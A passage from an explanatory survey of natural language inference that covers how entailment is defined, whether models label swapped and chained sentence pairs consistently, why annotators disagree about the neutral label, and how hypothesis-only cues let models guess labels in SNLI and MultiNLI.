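The possible-premise definition avoids this by adding ◇a, the condition that the premise is true in at least one world. An impossible premise then neither entails nor contradicts any hypothesis, so it is neutral to all of them. Every pair gets exactly one label, as in a corpus.

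Blanck and colleagues think this definition suits SNLI better because the dataset's premises are captions of real photos. If a caption is accurate, the photo shows a situation in which it is true, so the premise must be possible. Workers who followed the instructions never had to label a pair with an impossible premise, and a model trained on their labels is unlikely to learn the principle of explosion. *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation* (Feng and Hunter, 2024) checked 1,000 random pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, and found no inconsistent premises.

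The context for a model's response isn't guaranteed to be consistent. If two retrieved documents give different dates for the same event, the context as a whole can't be true. Under the strict conditional, it would both support and contradict every claim in the response. Under the possible-premise definition, it would support none of them, not even a claim on which both documents agree. A human reader would worry about the conflict only if the claim depended on the date.

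### Swapping and chaining labeled sentences

Under the strict conditional, contradiction works in both directions, because if no world makes a and b true together, their order doesn't matter. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, assumed this rule and tested whether models followed it. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SNLI and MultiNLI. When it labeled a pair of captions a contradiction in one order, it gave a different label in the other order about 60% of the time.

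They also tested whether a model's labels were consistent across three sentences. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin". The first sentence should therefore contradict the third, but an NLI model they tried broke this rule. They could remove most such inconsistencies by adding a penalty during training, for example whenever the probability of contradiction changed when the two sentences were swapped. With the penalties, a model trained on 1% of the labels was much more consistent than an ordinary one trained on all of them. This suggests that training on the labels alone doesn't teach a model these rules.

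However, Blanck and colleagues point out that the swapping rule isn't valid under every definition. Under the possible-premise definition, a possible sentence contradicts an impossible one, but in the other order the pair is neutral. The only thing that always holds after a swap is that b does not entail a. This gave them a way to compare the two definitions:

1. They had a language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, write new hypotheses for sentences that had been hypotheses in SNLI. This produced chains of three sentences, a, b and c.
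2. They replaced 75,000 of SNLI's training pairs with such pairs and trained a model based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.
3. They made new test pairs by swapping two sentences or by skipping the middle of a chain.
4. They kept the cases where the model had labeled the original pairs correctly, and counted how often its label for the new pair was one that each definition allows.

| Original labels | New pair (premise, hypothesis) | Strict conditional requires | Possible premise requires |
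|---|---|---|---|
| a contradicts b | b, a | contradiction: 79.5% | not entailment: 99.6% |
| a entails b, b contradicts c | c, a | contradiction: 74.3% | not entailment: 99.9% |
| a is neutral to b | b, a | not contradiction: 91.3% | nothing |
| a entails b | b, a | nothing | not contradiction: 97.6% |
| a entails b, b entails c | a, c | entailment: 96.8% | entailment: 96.8% |
| a entails b, b contradicts c | a, c | contradiction: 98.3% | contradiction: 98.3% |

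The model labeled 79.5% of the 3,023 swapped contradictions in the first row as contradictions, although the strict conditional requires that label for all of them. The possible-premise definition requires that none be labeled entailments, and 99.6% met this requirement. Blanck and colleagues conclude that the possible-premise definition fits the model better, but that they can't yet fully separate the two definitions. One rule that is valid only under the strict conditional also scored 99.5%.

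These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. "Not entailment" allows two of the three labels, including the one that the strict conditional requires, so the possible-premise definition could not have scored lower than the strict conditional in the first two rows. The two definitions also differ only on premises that can't be true. After a swap, the premise is a sentence that a worker wrote as a contradiction, such as "The pets are sitting on a couch". Pets can sit on couches, so the possible-premise definition also requires this pair to stay a contradiction. That definition could explain the 20.1% of pairs that became neutral only if a fifth of these sentences described something impossible, which is implausible for alternative photo captions.

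Blanck and colleagues read 50 of these cases and found a more ordinary explanation for many of them. In 25, the swap had reversed an anaphora, an expression that refers back to something already mentioned. If a caption begins "A man", the worker's sentence may begin "The man". After the swap, "a man" comes second, where it usually introduces somebody new, so neutral is a reasonable label, as with the two boats. Among 50 swapped pairs that stayed contradictions, only 8 had this problem. Another 7 of the neutral cases could pass as neutral in both orders, 3 had a premise containing "not", and 1 had a command as its premise, which leaves at least 14 of the 50 unexplained.

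Crowdworkers, who labeled each pair in SICK in both directions, also sometimes marked sentence A as contradicting B but not B as contradicting A. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022) traces most of these cases to the article "a", which the workers had no rule for interpreting. The paper corrects the labels by assuming that both sentences are about the same people and events, whichever article they use. One-way contradictions are therefore often caused by the coreference problem rather than a failure of logic.

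The 79.5% figure also depends on the training data. When Blanck and colleagues used pairs written by Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, 87.3% of the swapped contradictions stayed contradictions. This changed only about 14% of the training pairs, and the swapped sentences still came from SNLI. I think the best argument for the possible-premise definition is the origin of the captions, not this test.

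The chains are more informative about the looser RTE definition, under which a hypothesis only has to be "most likely true". Entailments don't always chain under that definition. "A man in a wetsuit is queuing in a supermarket" entails "A man is wearing a wetsuit", and a casual reader might accept that a man in a wetsuit is near water, but the man in the supermarket probably isn't. Entailments do chain under either of the modal definitions, and the model's predictions were consistent with this rule 96.8% of the time.

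Human labels may be less consistent. Two of the researchers labeled 20 pairs made by skipping the middle of a chain, and in five cases they agreed on a label that the chain ruled out. In one of these, the premise describes a man getting his feet wet in front of a wall with a picture of a face on it, and the hypothesis is that there is a man outdoors. The chain required entailment, but both researchers chose neutral. Twenty pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but such failures are to be expected if each step is very likely rather than certain.

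The model may also have got some chains right for the wrong reason. If a is neutral to b and b contradicts c, both definitions allow a and c to be either neutral or a contradiction. The model chose contradiction for 87.1% of these pairs. Blanck and colleagues noticed that the model generally tended to repeat a hypothesis's earlier label, even with a new premise.

### Is the whole consistent with its parts?

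Another way to test the logic is to split the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, broke hypotheses into "atoms", statements that each contain one piece of information. In one pair, a father and his daughter are riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". According to their labels, the premise entails the atoms that there are two people and that people are cutting grass. It contradicts the atoms that the two people are men and that they cut the grass by hand. (Accepting that anyone is cutting grass is generous, since the mower is on a street.)

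They expected a consistent model to follow three rules:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every atom.
- If it contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts at least one atom.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom is neutral and the premise contradicts none.

The rules for entailment and neutral follow from the modal definitions, but the rule for contradiction doesn't. Suppose the premise is "Exactly one of the twins, Tom and Mia, is asleep" and the hypothesis is "Tom and Mia are asleep". The premise contradicts the hypothesis, but it is neutral towards "Tom is asleep" and "Mia is asleep" taken separately. Such cases are probably rare among photo captions. They matter more when a response is split into separate claims, because each claim can be neutral even though the whole response contradicts the context.

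Srikanth and Rudinger tested six language models on 1,000 SNLI pairs with 3,263 atoms. Each model first decided which atoms followed from the hypothesis, and the researchers used only those to check its consistency. GPT-4o mini got the most overall labels right (89.8%), but its labels were consistent for only 84.0% of the pairs. GPT-4o got 88.5% right and was consistent for 87.9% of the pairs. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

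Consistency was much lower where the overall label was wrong. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 88.2% on correctly labeled pairs to 41.2% on incorrectly labeled pairs. Inconsistent labels are therefore a useful warning that the overall label may be wrong. But for all six models, combining the labels of the atoms gave a less accurate overall label than asking about the whole hypothesis.

Some inconsistencies have causes other than faulty reasoning about the premise. In one pair, a man is cycling on a paved trail and the hypothesis is that he is riding on the sidewalk. GPT-4o correctly labeled this pair neutral, but then wrongly classified the atom about the sidewalk as not following from the hypothesis, which removed the only neutral atom from the test. Splitting a hypothesis into atoms can also remove the connection between a person in the premise and the same person in the hypothesis. Some atoms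 are awkward sentences of a kind that SNLI rarely contains, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich".

The simplest consistency rule is that a sentence entails itself, at least if it can be true. de Paiva, Gao and colleagues tested this with sentences from mathematical writing in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) and found 3 failures in 2,312 pairs. In their first, smaller trial, the language model labelled a pair neutral even though both sentences were "We do not include any guiding examples." It explained that there was no inference to draw between identical statements.

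### A judge and a person on the street

Neither modal definition settles how strictly to read the words. A woman cutting a tomato may be cutting it into squares, but most people would accept that she is "slicing" it. Kalouli and colleagues think that many disputed labels come from this choice between a strict and a loose reading, and that one label per pair can't represent both. They propose asking for two labels, one from a judge in court who reads strictly and one from a "person on the street" who uses common sense. If a group of people is on a beach, the judge would label "near the sea" neutral, because lakes have beaches too. The person on the street would probably label it an entailment.

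They relabeled SICK this way. They used five logic-based programs and the original labels to settle about two thirds of its 9,927 pairs, and labeled the other 3,138 by hand. The strict and common-sense labels differed for 307 of the hand-labeled pairs, or about 10%.

They also asked crowdworkers the two questions about 100 MultiNLI pairs on which the original five annotators had disagreed. The majority gave 45 pairs the same label from both points of view. Another 38 were neutral to the judge but entailments to the person on the street. In one of these, the premise is that the magazine Slate will mostly not appear next week, the third and last of its summer weeks off, and the hypothesis is that Slate "won't be published much this summer". Because all 100 pairs were disputed, the share with two different labels would be lower in MultiNLI as a whole.

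The modal definitions can represent most of this difference. A judge considers every world in which the premise is true, including worlds with beaches on lakes. The person on the street considers only the usual ones, so fewer exceptions can rule out an entailment. If this is the only difference, common sense can turn a neutral pair into an entailment or a contradiction, but never the other way around. The 100 MultiNLI pairs fit this pattern, since none went from a clear entailment or contradiction for the judge to neutral for the person on the street.

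A few SICK pairs do not fit. In one, the premise is that a girl is eating a cupcake, and the hypothesis is that a woman is eating one. Kalouli and colleagues call this an entailment on a strict dictionary reading, where only gender matters, and neutral on a common-sense reading, where the girl is a child. Changing the set of worlds can't account for this difference, because the two readings give "woman" different meanings.

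Asking for strictness doesn't remove disagreement, either. Kalouli and colleagues expected everyone to agree on the strict label, but their own agreement on the pairs they labeled by hand had a kappa of 0.635. Mathematicians disagree too, even though mathematical sentences are supposed to be precise. The mathematicians among de Paiva and colleagues labeled 89 pairs that GPT-4 had written about mathematical texts and agreed on 80. In another pair, the premise is that some axioms "resemble" those for a certain kind of category, and the hypothesis is that they are those axioms. Some readers take "resemble" to mean "are almost equal to" and others take it to imply a difference, so the pair could be an entailment or a contradiction.

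### What the premise leaves out

A caption leaves out most of a scene, so a reader has to decide how to treat what it omits. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalized in 1978, anything the premise doesn't state or imply is false. People read a train timetable this way when they conclude that there is no 3:15 train because none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, whatever the premise omits is unknown. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) gives an example in which the only information is that Bob and Cam are students. The closed-world assumption implies that Alice is not a student, while the open-world assumption leaves it unknown.

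A fully closed world has no neutral label. *FaiRR* (2022), a paper on step-by-step reasoning in natural language, explains that a statement in a closed world can only be true or false, while an open world also allows "unknown". If SNLI's workers had treated captions as closed worlds, "The woman has brown hair" would have contradicted a caption that doesn't mention her hair.

*Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) describes a pair in which a woman in a black dress and flat shoes waits to cross the street. The hypothesis that she is carrying a purse is neutral, because the caption doesn't mention one. In another pair, a man is wearing "only" red pants, and the hypothesis that he is wearing a black shirt is a contradiction, because "only" rules out other clothes. The NLI model in that study did not account for this and incorrectly predicted neutral.

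But SNLI's workers sometimes treated a description as complete without any such word, as they did with the race car and the lonely road. Blanck and colleagues suspect that SNLI has an implicit closed-world assumption, in which a caption describes its scene "exhaustively enough", but they leave this for future work. Perhaps workers assumed that a caption mentions the main people and what they are doing, but not details such as a purse. Computer scientists call this a local closed-world assumption because it applies only to some kinds of facts.

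A reader who treats a description as complete in effect adds "and nothing else of this kind" to the premise, without changing the definition of the labels. Two readers can use the same definition and still choose different labels because one has implicitly added more to the premise.

Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, tested whether current language models follow an explicit rule about omissions. In one of their scenarios, a service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record says that it passed the tests and doesn't mention approval. May it go into production? The correct answer depends on the rule in the prompt:

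- If the record may be incomplete, the answer is "unknown".
- If everything missing from the record is false, the answer is "false".
- If the record is complete only for certain kinds of facts, the answer is "false" when the question concerns one of those kinds and "unknown" otherwise.

The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each with all three rules. Models had the most trouble with the third rule. When the rule made a missing fact false, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered correctly 62% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 57%, often answering "unknown" instead. Both were right every time the missing fact should have stayed unknown. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly everything correctly, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

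These prompts stated which facts were complete, whereas readers of an ordinary document usually have to work that out. Suppose a response names someone as a director of a company. If the context is the company's full list of directors and the name isn't on it, the context contradicts the response. If the context is a news article that mentions two other directors, the claim is merely unsupported.

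## Why do annotators disagree, above all about neutral?

Annotators may choose different labels because they assume different details that the premise leaves out, but they also get tired, misread sentences and click the wrong button. A majority vote is a sensible way to remove such mistakes, but it also hides real differences of opinion. To find out how common these differences are, researchers have asked far more than five people about the same pair.

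### Mistakes or lasting disagreement?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, the second RTE challenge, a collection of common-sense inferences and a collection of tests for particular linguistic phenomena. For each pair, fifty people rated the hypothesis on a slider from definitely false to definitely true, where the middle meant it could be either. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

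If every pair has one right answer and people miss it by random amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve. A difficult pair would have a wider curve, but still only one peak. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this as follows:

1. They set aside ten of the ratings for each pair.
2. They fitted two models to the other ratings, a single bell curve and a mixture that could combine several.
3. They compared how well the two models predicted the ten ratings they had set aside.

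Step 3 was needed because the mixture might otherwise look better only by fitting chance patterns in the data. For most pairs the mixture had no advantage, so a single value described people's opinions well. But 20% of the pairs had a second peak that carried more than a fifth of the weight, and extra peaks generally helped to predict the new ratings. The answer for one disputed pair depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and for another on whether what someone "confesses" has to be true.

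Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the three labels but collected 100 votes per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI, all with a label that only three of the original five annotators had agreed on. Workers first had to pass a test of easy pairs, and about 40% failed. More easy pairs were mixed in with the real ones to catch workers who stopped paying attention.

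The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Some of the original splits were due to chance. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Other splits reflected real disagreement, as in a pair where the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". For that pair, 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

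Five votes are too few to settle close cases, even if every annotator is careful. If 60% of all readers would choose entailment and 40% neutral, five readers chosen at random would still produce a neutral majority about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for 100 readers.

The larger panels gave stable results. Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels from a separate group of people for each of 200 pairs per corpus. The second group's majority matched the first group's for 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, but it matched the original five-person majority for only 78% and 66%. The two groups also divided their votes in similar proportions, so a split like the one over the parachute would probably reappear with new annotators.

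These were the most contentious pairs, though. The changed labels amount to only about 4% of SNLI's full development set and 5% of MultiNLI's.

### What do they disagree about?

Jiang and de Marneffe looked for the causes in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*. They studied 450 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, plus 60 pairs with no majority label, and found ten causes. Some come from uncertainty about what the sentences mean, some from gaps in the instructions and some from annotators' habits. These are six of the ten, with the number of the 450 pairs that each one affects (a pair can have several causes):

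| Cause | Pairs | Example (premise → hypothesis) | Entailment / neutral / contradiction votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A likely but uncertain inference | 165 | Someone says "It's absurd" and Sir James nods → Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| The meaning of a word | 124 | Technological advances come in waves → Advances in electronics come in waves | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Coreference | 75 | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister → Jahangir was Mughal Prime Minister | 24 / 45 / 31 |
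| A small added detail | 51 | 58% of a company's beds are empty → 58% are empty, "said the report" | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| A question as the hypothesis | 15 | Do you have small kids? → Do you have any children? | 65 / 33 / 2 |
| Something the premise takes for granted | 12 | What changed? → Nothing changed. | 4 / 76 / 20 |

Votes can split for different reasons. Readers probably agree about what happened when Sir James nodded, but not about whether a nod makes agreement likely enough for entailment. In the Jahangir pair, they disagree about what the sentences refer to. If both sentences are about the same term in office, the hypothesis is false, but if he and his father-in-law could have served at different times, it is neutral. The 31 votes for contradiction don't mean that anyone thought the hypothesis had a 31% chance of being false. Jiang and de Marneffe distinguished these two kinds of disagreement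 by reading the pairs, and left later experiments to test whether annotators think this way.

Annotators don't always disagree when a hypothesis adds something that the premise doesn't mention. Almost everyone accepted a hypothesis that added "said the report", although the premise doesn't mention a report. In another pair, the premise lists beaches where people can hire windsurfing equipment, and only 7 of 100 annotators accepted the hypothesis that it is available "all year round". Jiang and de Marneffe think that people overlook an addition more easily when it is not the main point of the sentence. This is awkward for anyone who uses the labels to check a model's response, since the check should catch an invented source.

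The list of causes is based on what linguists noticed, and annotators may have had other reasons for their labels. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, therefore had at least ten people label each of 122 MultiNLI pairs and explain their choices. The explanations fit the same general causes, but often not the ones the linguists had assigned to that pair. Agreement between the linguists' causes and those found in the explanations was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 between the two linguists in the earlier study.

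Another cause, found in the explanations for 28 of the 122 pairs, was that annotators disagreed about which part of the hypothesis mattered. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this position. Some annotators considered whether the following was very large, while others considered whether his position was the reason for it. Splitting the hypothesis into atoms, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, would separate these two questions.

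Annotators who choose the same label may still understand the text differently. In one pair, the premise had a speaker who was sick of winter, and two annotators labeled "I'm so sick of summer" a contradiction. One reasoned that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other thought that someone who hates how dead everything looks in winter probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found such differences in about 13% of the pairs. Clear misreadings were rare, with only 6 among 1,415 explanations.

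### Is neutral really two labels?

SNLI's annotators agreed least about neutral, and the larger panels show the same pattern. Jiang and de Marneffe collected 604 ChaosNLI pairs on which no label had as many as 60 of the 100 votes. They then recorded which labels had at least 20:

| Labels with at least 20 votes | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment and neutral | 291 | 48% |
| Neutral and contradiction | 205 | 34% |
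| All three | 76 | 13% |
| Entailment and contradiction | 32 | 5% |

Neutral is one of the disputed labels in 95% of these pairs, partly because it borders on both of the others.

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that a deeper problem is that annotators use neutral in two incompatible ways. The annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction in a "true neutral", and strong reasons for both in a "conflicting neutral". Their example of a conflicting neutral is an SNLI pair about whether two embracing people face the same direction. In an ordinary hug they face opposite ways, but if one is hugging the other from behind, they face the same way. The pair has no gold label in SNLI, but Nighojkar and colleagues would keep it as a conflicting neutral.

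The distinction makes sense, but their evidence for it is indirect. They had no explanations from annotators, so they treated neutral pairs with low agreement as conflicting and those with high agreement as true neutrals. They trained five language models on SNLI and MultiNLI with four labels instead of three, trying four ways to create the extra label. Three split one label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) into high-agreement and low-agreement versions. The fourth put every low-agreement pair into a new "disagreement" class and consistently gave the worst results.

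That is a reasonable argument against a catch-all class but a weak one for two kinds of neutral, since dividing entailment or contradiction also worked better than the catch-all class. A low-agreement neutral may also have three votes for neutral and two for entailment, and those votes are no evidence of a strong reason for contradiction. Nighojkar and colleagues found that their conflicting neutrals were slightly longer and harder to read, but call the difference "marginal and inconclusive".

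Only 108 of the 604 disputed pairs, or 18%, had at least 20 votes each for entailment and contradiction. That split would be more common if strong reasons on both sides were the usual cause of disagreement. Conflicting neutrals do exist, but the conflict is often between people rather than in one person's mind, and people who face such a pair may not choose neutral at all. In one MultiNLI pair, a speaker complains that a venue isn't large enough and that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". The hypothesis is that it doesn't hold many people. Three of the original annotators chose entailment, two chose contradiction and none chose neutral.

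Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) studied the neutral label more directly in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. They took 225 SNLI pairs whose original label was neutral and had five people from a pool of 21 label each pair again. Each person also gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

| Votes | Pairs | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 105 | 5.39 |
| Four to one | 68 | 4.94 |
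| Three to two | 39 | 4.67 |
| Three, one and one | 9 | 4.82 |
| Two, two and one | 4 | 4.75 |

Fewer than half of the pairs were unanimous. Most pairs kept neutral as their majority label, but 31 moved to entailment. People were less confident when they disagreed, but still fairly confident. In one pair, the premise is that a dog is playing with a football, and the hypothesis is that the dog is happy. Two people chose entailment because a dog at play is most likely happy, and three chose neutral because it is hard to tell whether a dog is happy. Such confident disagreement suggests that each person had settled on one interpretation, since someone who saw strong reasons on both sides would presumably feel less sure.

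Most of the annotators were not native English speakers, and three had co-written the study, although the main findings held without those three. Riedler and colleagues chose two thirds of the pairs because their labels had changed in an earlier dataset that replaced the caption with a photo, so the share that moved to entailment may be different for SNLI's neutral pairs in general.

Neutral may also cover more than two kinds of pair. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) distinguishes pairs about unrelated topics, pairs in which the way people use language blocks an inference, and pairs in which the hypothesis is more specific than the premise. Some examples in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), a study of annotators' explanations, fit none of these very well. One annotator, for example, chose neutral because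 the statement was "nonsensical".

Torres-Moreno and colleagues base their list on earlier research rather than a new count. They think the variety within neutral partly explains why their program labeled 96% of SICK pairs correctly when neutral pairs were left out, but only 83% when they were included. However, choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three, whatever the third one contains. Their program was also slightly better at recognizing neutral than either of the other labels, perhaps because neutral pairs make up more than half of the test set.

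### Does more information help?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because a short premise leaves too much out, in which case a longer one should reduce disagreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia and created each hypothesis by replacing one word with a related word, such as "boating" with "picnicking". Some raters saw only the two words, some saw both sentences, and others saw the hypothesis with the full paragraph containing the original sentence.

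Disagreement increased with the amount of text people saw. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. When they saw only the words, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group leaned toward contradiction and a smaller one stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that people rely on shared default meanings when they see very little text, whereas a paragraph gives them more material for drawing their own conclusions.

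Longer texts also tire raters, who then give more scattered answers. Fatigue alone should not produce separate peaks, so the mixture's advantage over a single bell curve is a better measure of real disagreement. That advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was almost the same for paragraphs, at 0.22. The study therefore doesn't establish that paragraphs divide readers more than sentences do, but it gives no sign that paragraphs reduce disagreement.

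Photos didn't reliably reduce disagreement either. When Riedler and colleagues showed the same five people the photo in place of the caption, disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. For the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five had labelled "A hunter is posing with his dog" neutral. The photo resolved some uncertainties but added details to interpret. Two people still chose neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one chose entailment.

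### How should a corpus record disagreement?

The simplest change is to add a fourth label for disputed pairs. Jiang and de Marneffe trained RoBERTa to use one called "Complicated". In its best run, the model found 64% of the complicated pairs, and about 60% of the pairs it gave this label were actually complicated. The label is hard to learn because it combines so many problems, and it doesn't show which of the usual labels are in dispute. Jiang and de Marneffe preferred a second model that could return more than one of the usual labels, such as both entailment and neutral, because it recovered more of the possible interpretations.

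A set of labels is more useful if it comes with an explanation of when each one applies. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) presents AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 examples, of which 35% have more than one label. For each label of an ambiguous example, the dataset includes a rewrite of the text that makes the intended meaning clear. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, propose that a system should look for ambiguity before it chooses a label, though they found no dataset that marks the different types of ambiguity. Such rewrites would help with the Jahangir example, where one could specify the term in office, but they would help less with the Sir James example, because people can understand every word and still disagree about what a nod proves.

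Another option is to replace the labels with a probability. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked people how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, for 61,597 SNLI pairs. The resulting dataset, UNLI, shows how much the neutral label covers. These five hypotheses all have the label neutral in SNLI, with the premise "A man is singing into a microphone":

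| Hypothesis | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

Nighojkar and colleagues object that UNLI hides disagreement. Each score is an average of only two or three ratings, and the dataset omits the individual ratings. A score of 0.5 could mean that two people thought the hypothesis had an even chance of being true, or that one thought it impossible and the other certain. Some scores also look like mistakes. The hypothesis "A man sits on a ledge" has a score of 0.88 for a premise about a woman sitting on a ledge, although four of SNLI's five annotators chose contradiction.

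Their other criticism, that raters didn't know where to put neutral, is less convincing. It rests on neutral pairs having scores across the whole scale, with a cluster near zero. But the raters were estimating likelihood, not placing labels on a scale, and a man with a microphone is unlikely to be singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. The instructions also gave example pairs with suggested probabilities.

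Nighojkar and colleagues also cite *Embracing Ambiguity* (2021), among other studies, as evidence that training on UNLI can make models worse at other tasks. That study converted each score into a distribution over the three labels, which may partly explain the result. A more basic problem with using probabilities to check responses is that a high probability would make an unsupported detail look acceptable. For example, the singer is probably on a stage, but the caption doesn't say so.

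Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie and colleagues, instead propose keeping the whole distribution of votes and testing whether models can predict it. This avoids treating a 50–50 split as a clear answer. Nie and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where the majority label can be close to arbitrary. But they paid up to about five cents per vote, so collecting 100 votes for each pair in a corpus the size of SNLI could cost nearly $3 million. Many uses also require a yes or no, and a distribution doesn't show why people disagreed or which of them had made a mistake.

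Explanations can help with both of these problems. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 MultiNLI pairs and write 1,933 explanations. As *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes, the same people returned two months later and judged all the labels and explanations blind. A label counts as a legitimate alternative if the reason for it is valid, and as an error if not. The repeated judgments also let researchers separate the difficulty of a pair from lasting differences between annotators.

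This is slow work, and with four people per pair, whether a reason is valid still depends on a few opinions. Earlier models had difficulty automating it. GPT-4 was the best system Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried for finding errors, but it did worse than people. Jiang and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 write explanations, and only about 60% were both plausible and consistent with the label. Both models are now old, so current ones may do much better.

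## Do models trained on these labels compare the two texts?

The habits that SNLI's workers fell into when they wrote sentences to fit a label let a model guess many of the labels without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrate this with the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

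| Label | Habit | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Replace details with something vaguer | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Neutral | Add a purpose | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Contradiction | Add a negation | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. Their example about two dogs used "animals outdoors" for entailment and running "to catch a stick" for neutral. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most closely tied to entailment, and statements of purpose were typical of neutral hypotheses. For contradictions, workers often wrote that somebody was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer, because adding a detail takes more words. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation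 marks) are neutral.

### How much can a model guess from the hypothesis?

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of adjacent words as features. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did this for ten datasets with a neural network. It beat the most common label on six of them. These are four of the ten:

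| Corpus | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| Multiple premises (Lai and colleagues) | Simplified versions of existing captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

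The comparison suggests that writing hypotheses to fit a given label causes most of the problem, especially since SNLI and the multiple-premise corpus both use Flickr30k captions. But the two corpora at the bottom have only about 10,000 pairs each, so the network also had far fewer examples to learn cues from. Other ways of building a dataset can leave cues too. In one dataset built by automatic word substitution, ungrammatical hypotheses were usually not entailed. In another, the network could use knowledge of the world to predict, without the premise, that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false.

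These results show that cues exist, but a model given both texts might not rely on them. To test whether it does, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier labeled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it labeled incorrectly. The best of three ordinary NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. It clearly benefited from the cues, but it must also have used the premise, because the cues point to the wrong label in the hard pairs.

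*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaces every premise with "Something is happening," so a model that still predicts the original label must be getting it from the hypothesis. RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing. However, a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, cited in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), found that such models do use the premise when given a real one.

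A judge that relied on these cues would score a response by its style. It might mark "The drug did not lower blood pressure" as contradicted because it contains "not", even if the context reports that result. It would also tend to accept vague statements and reject detailed ones, so a model could score better by saying less.

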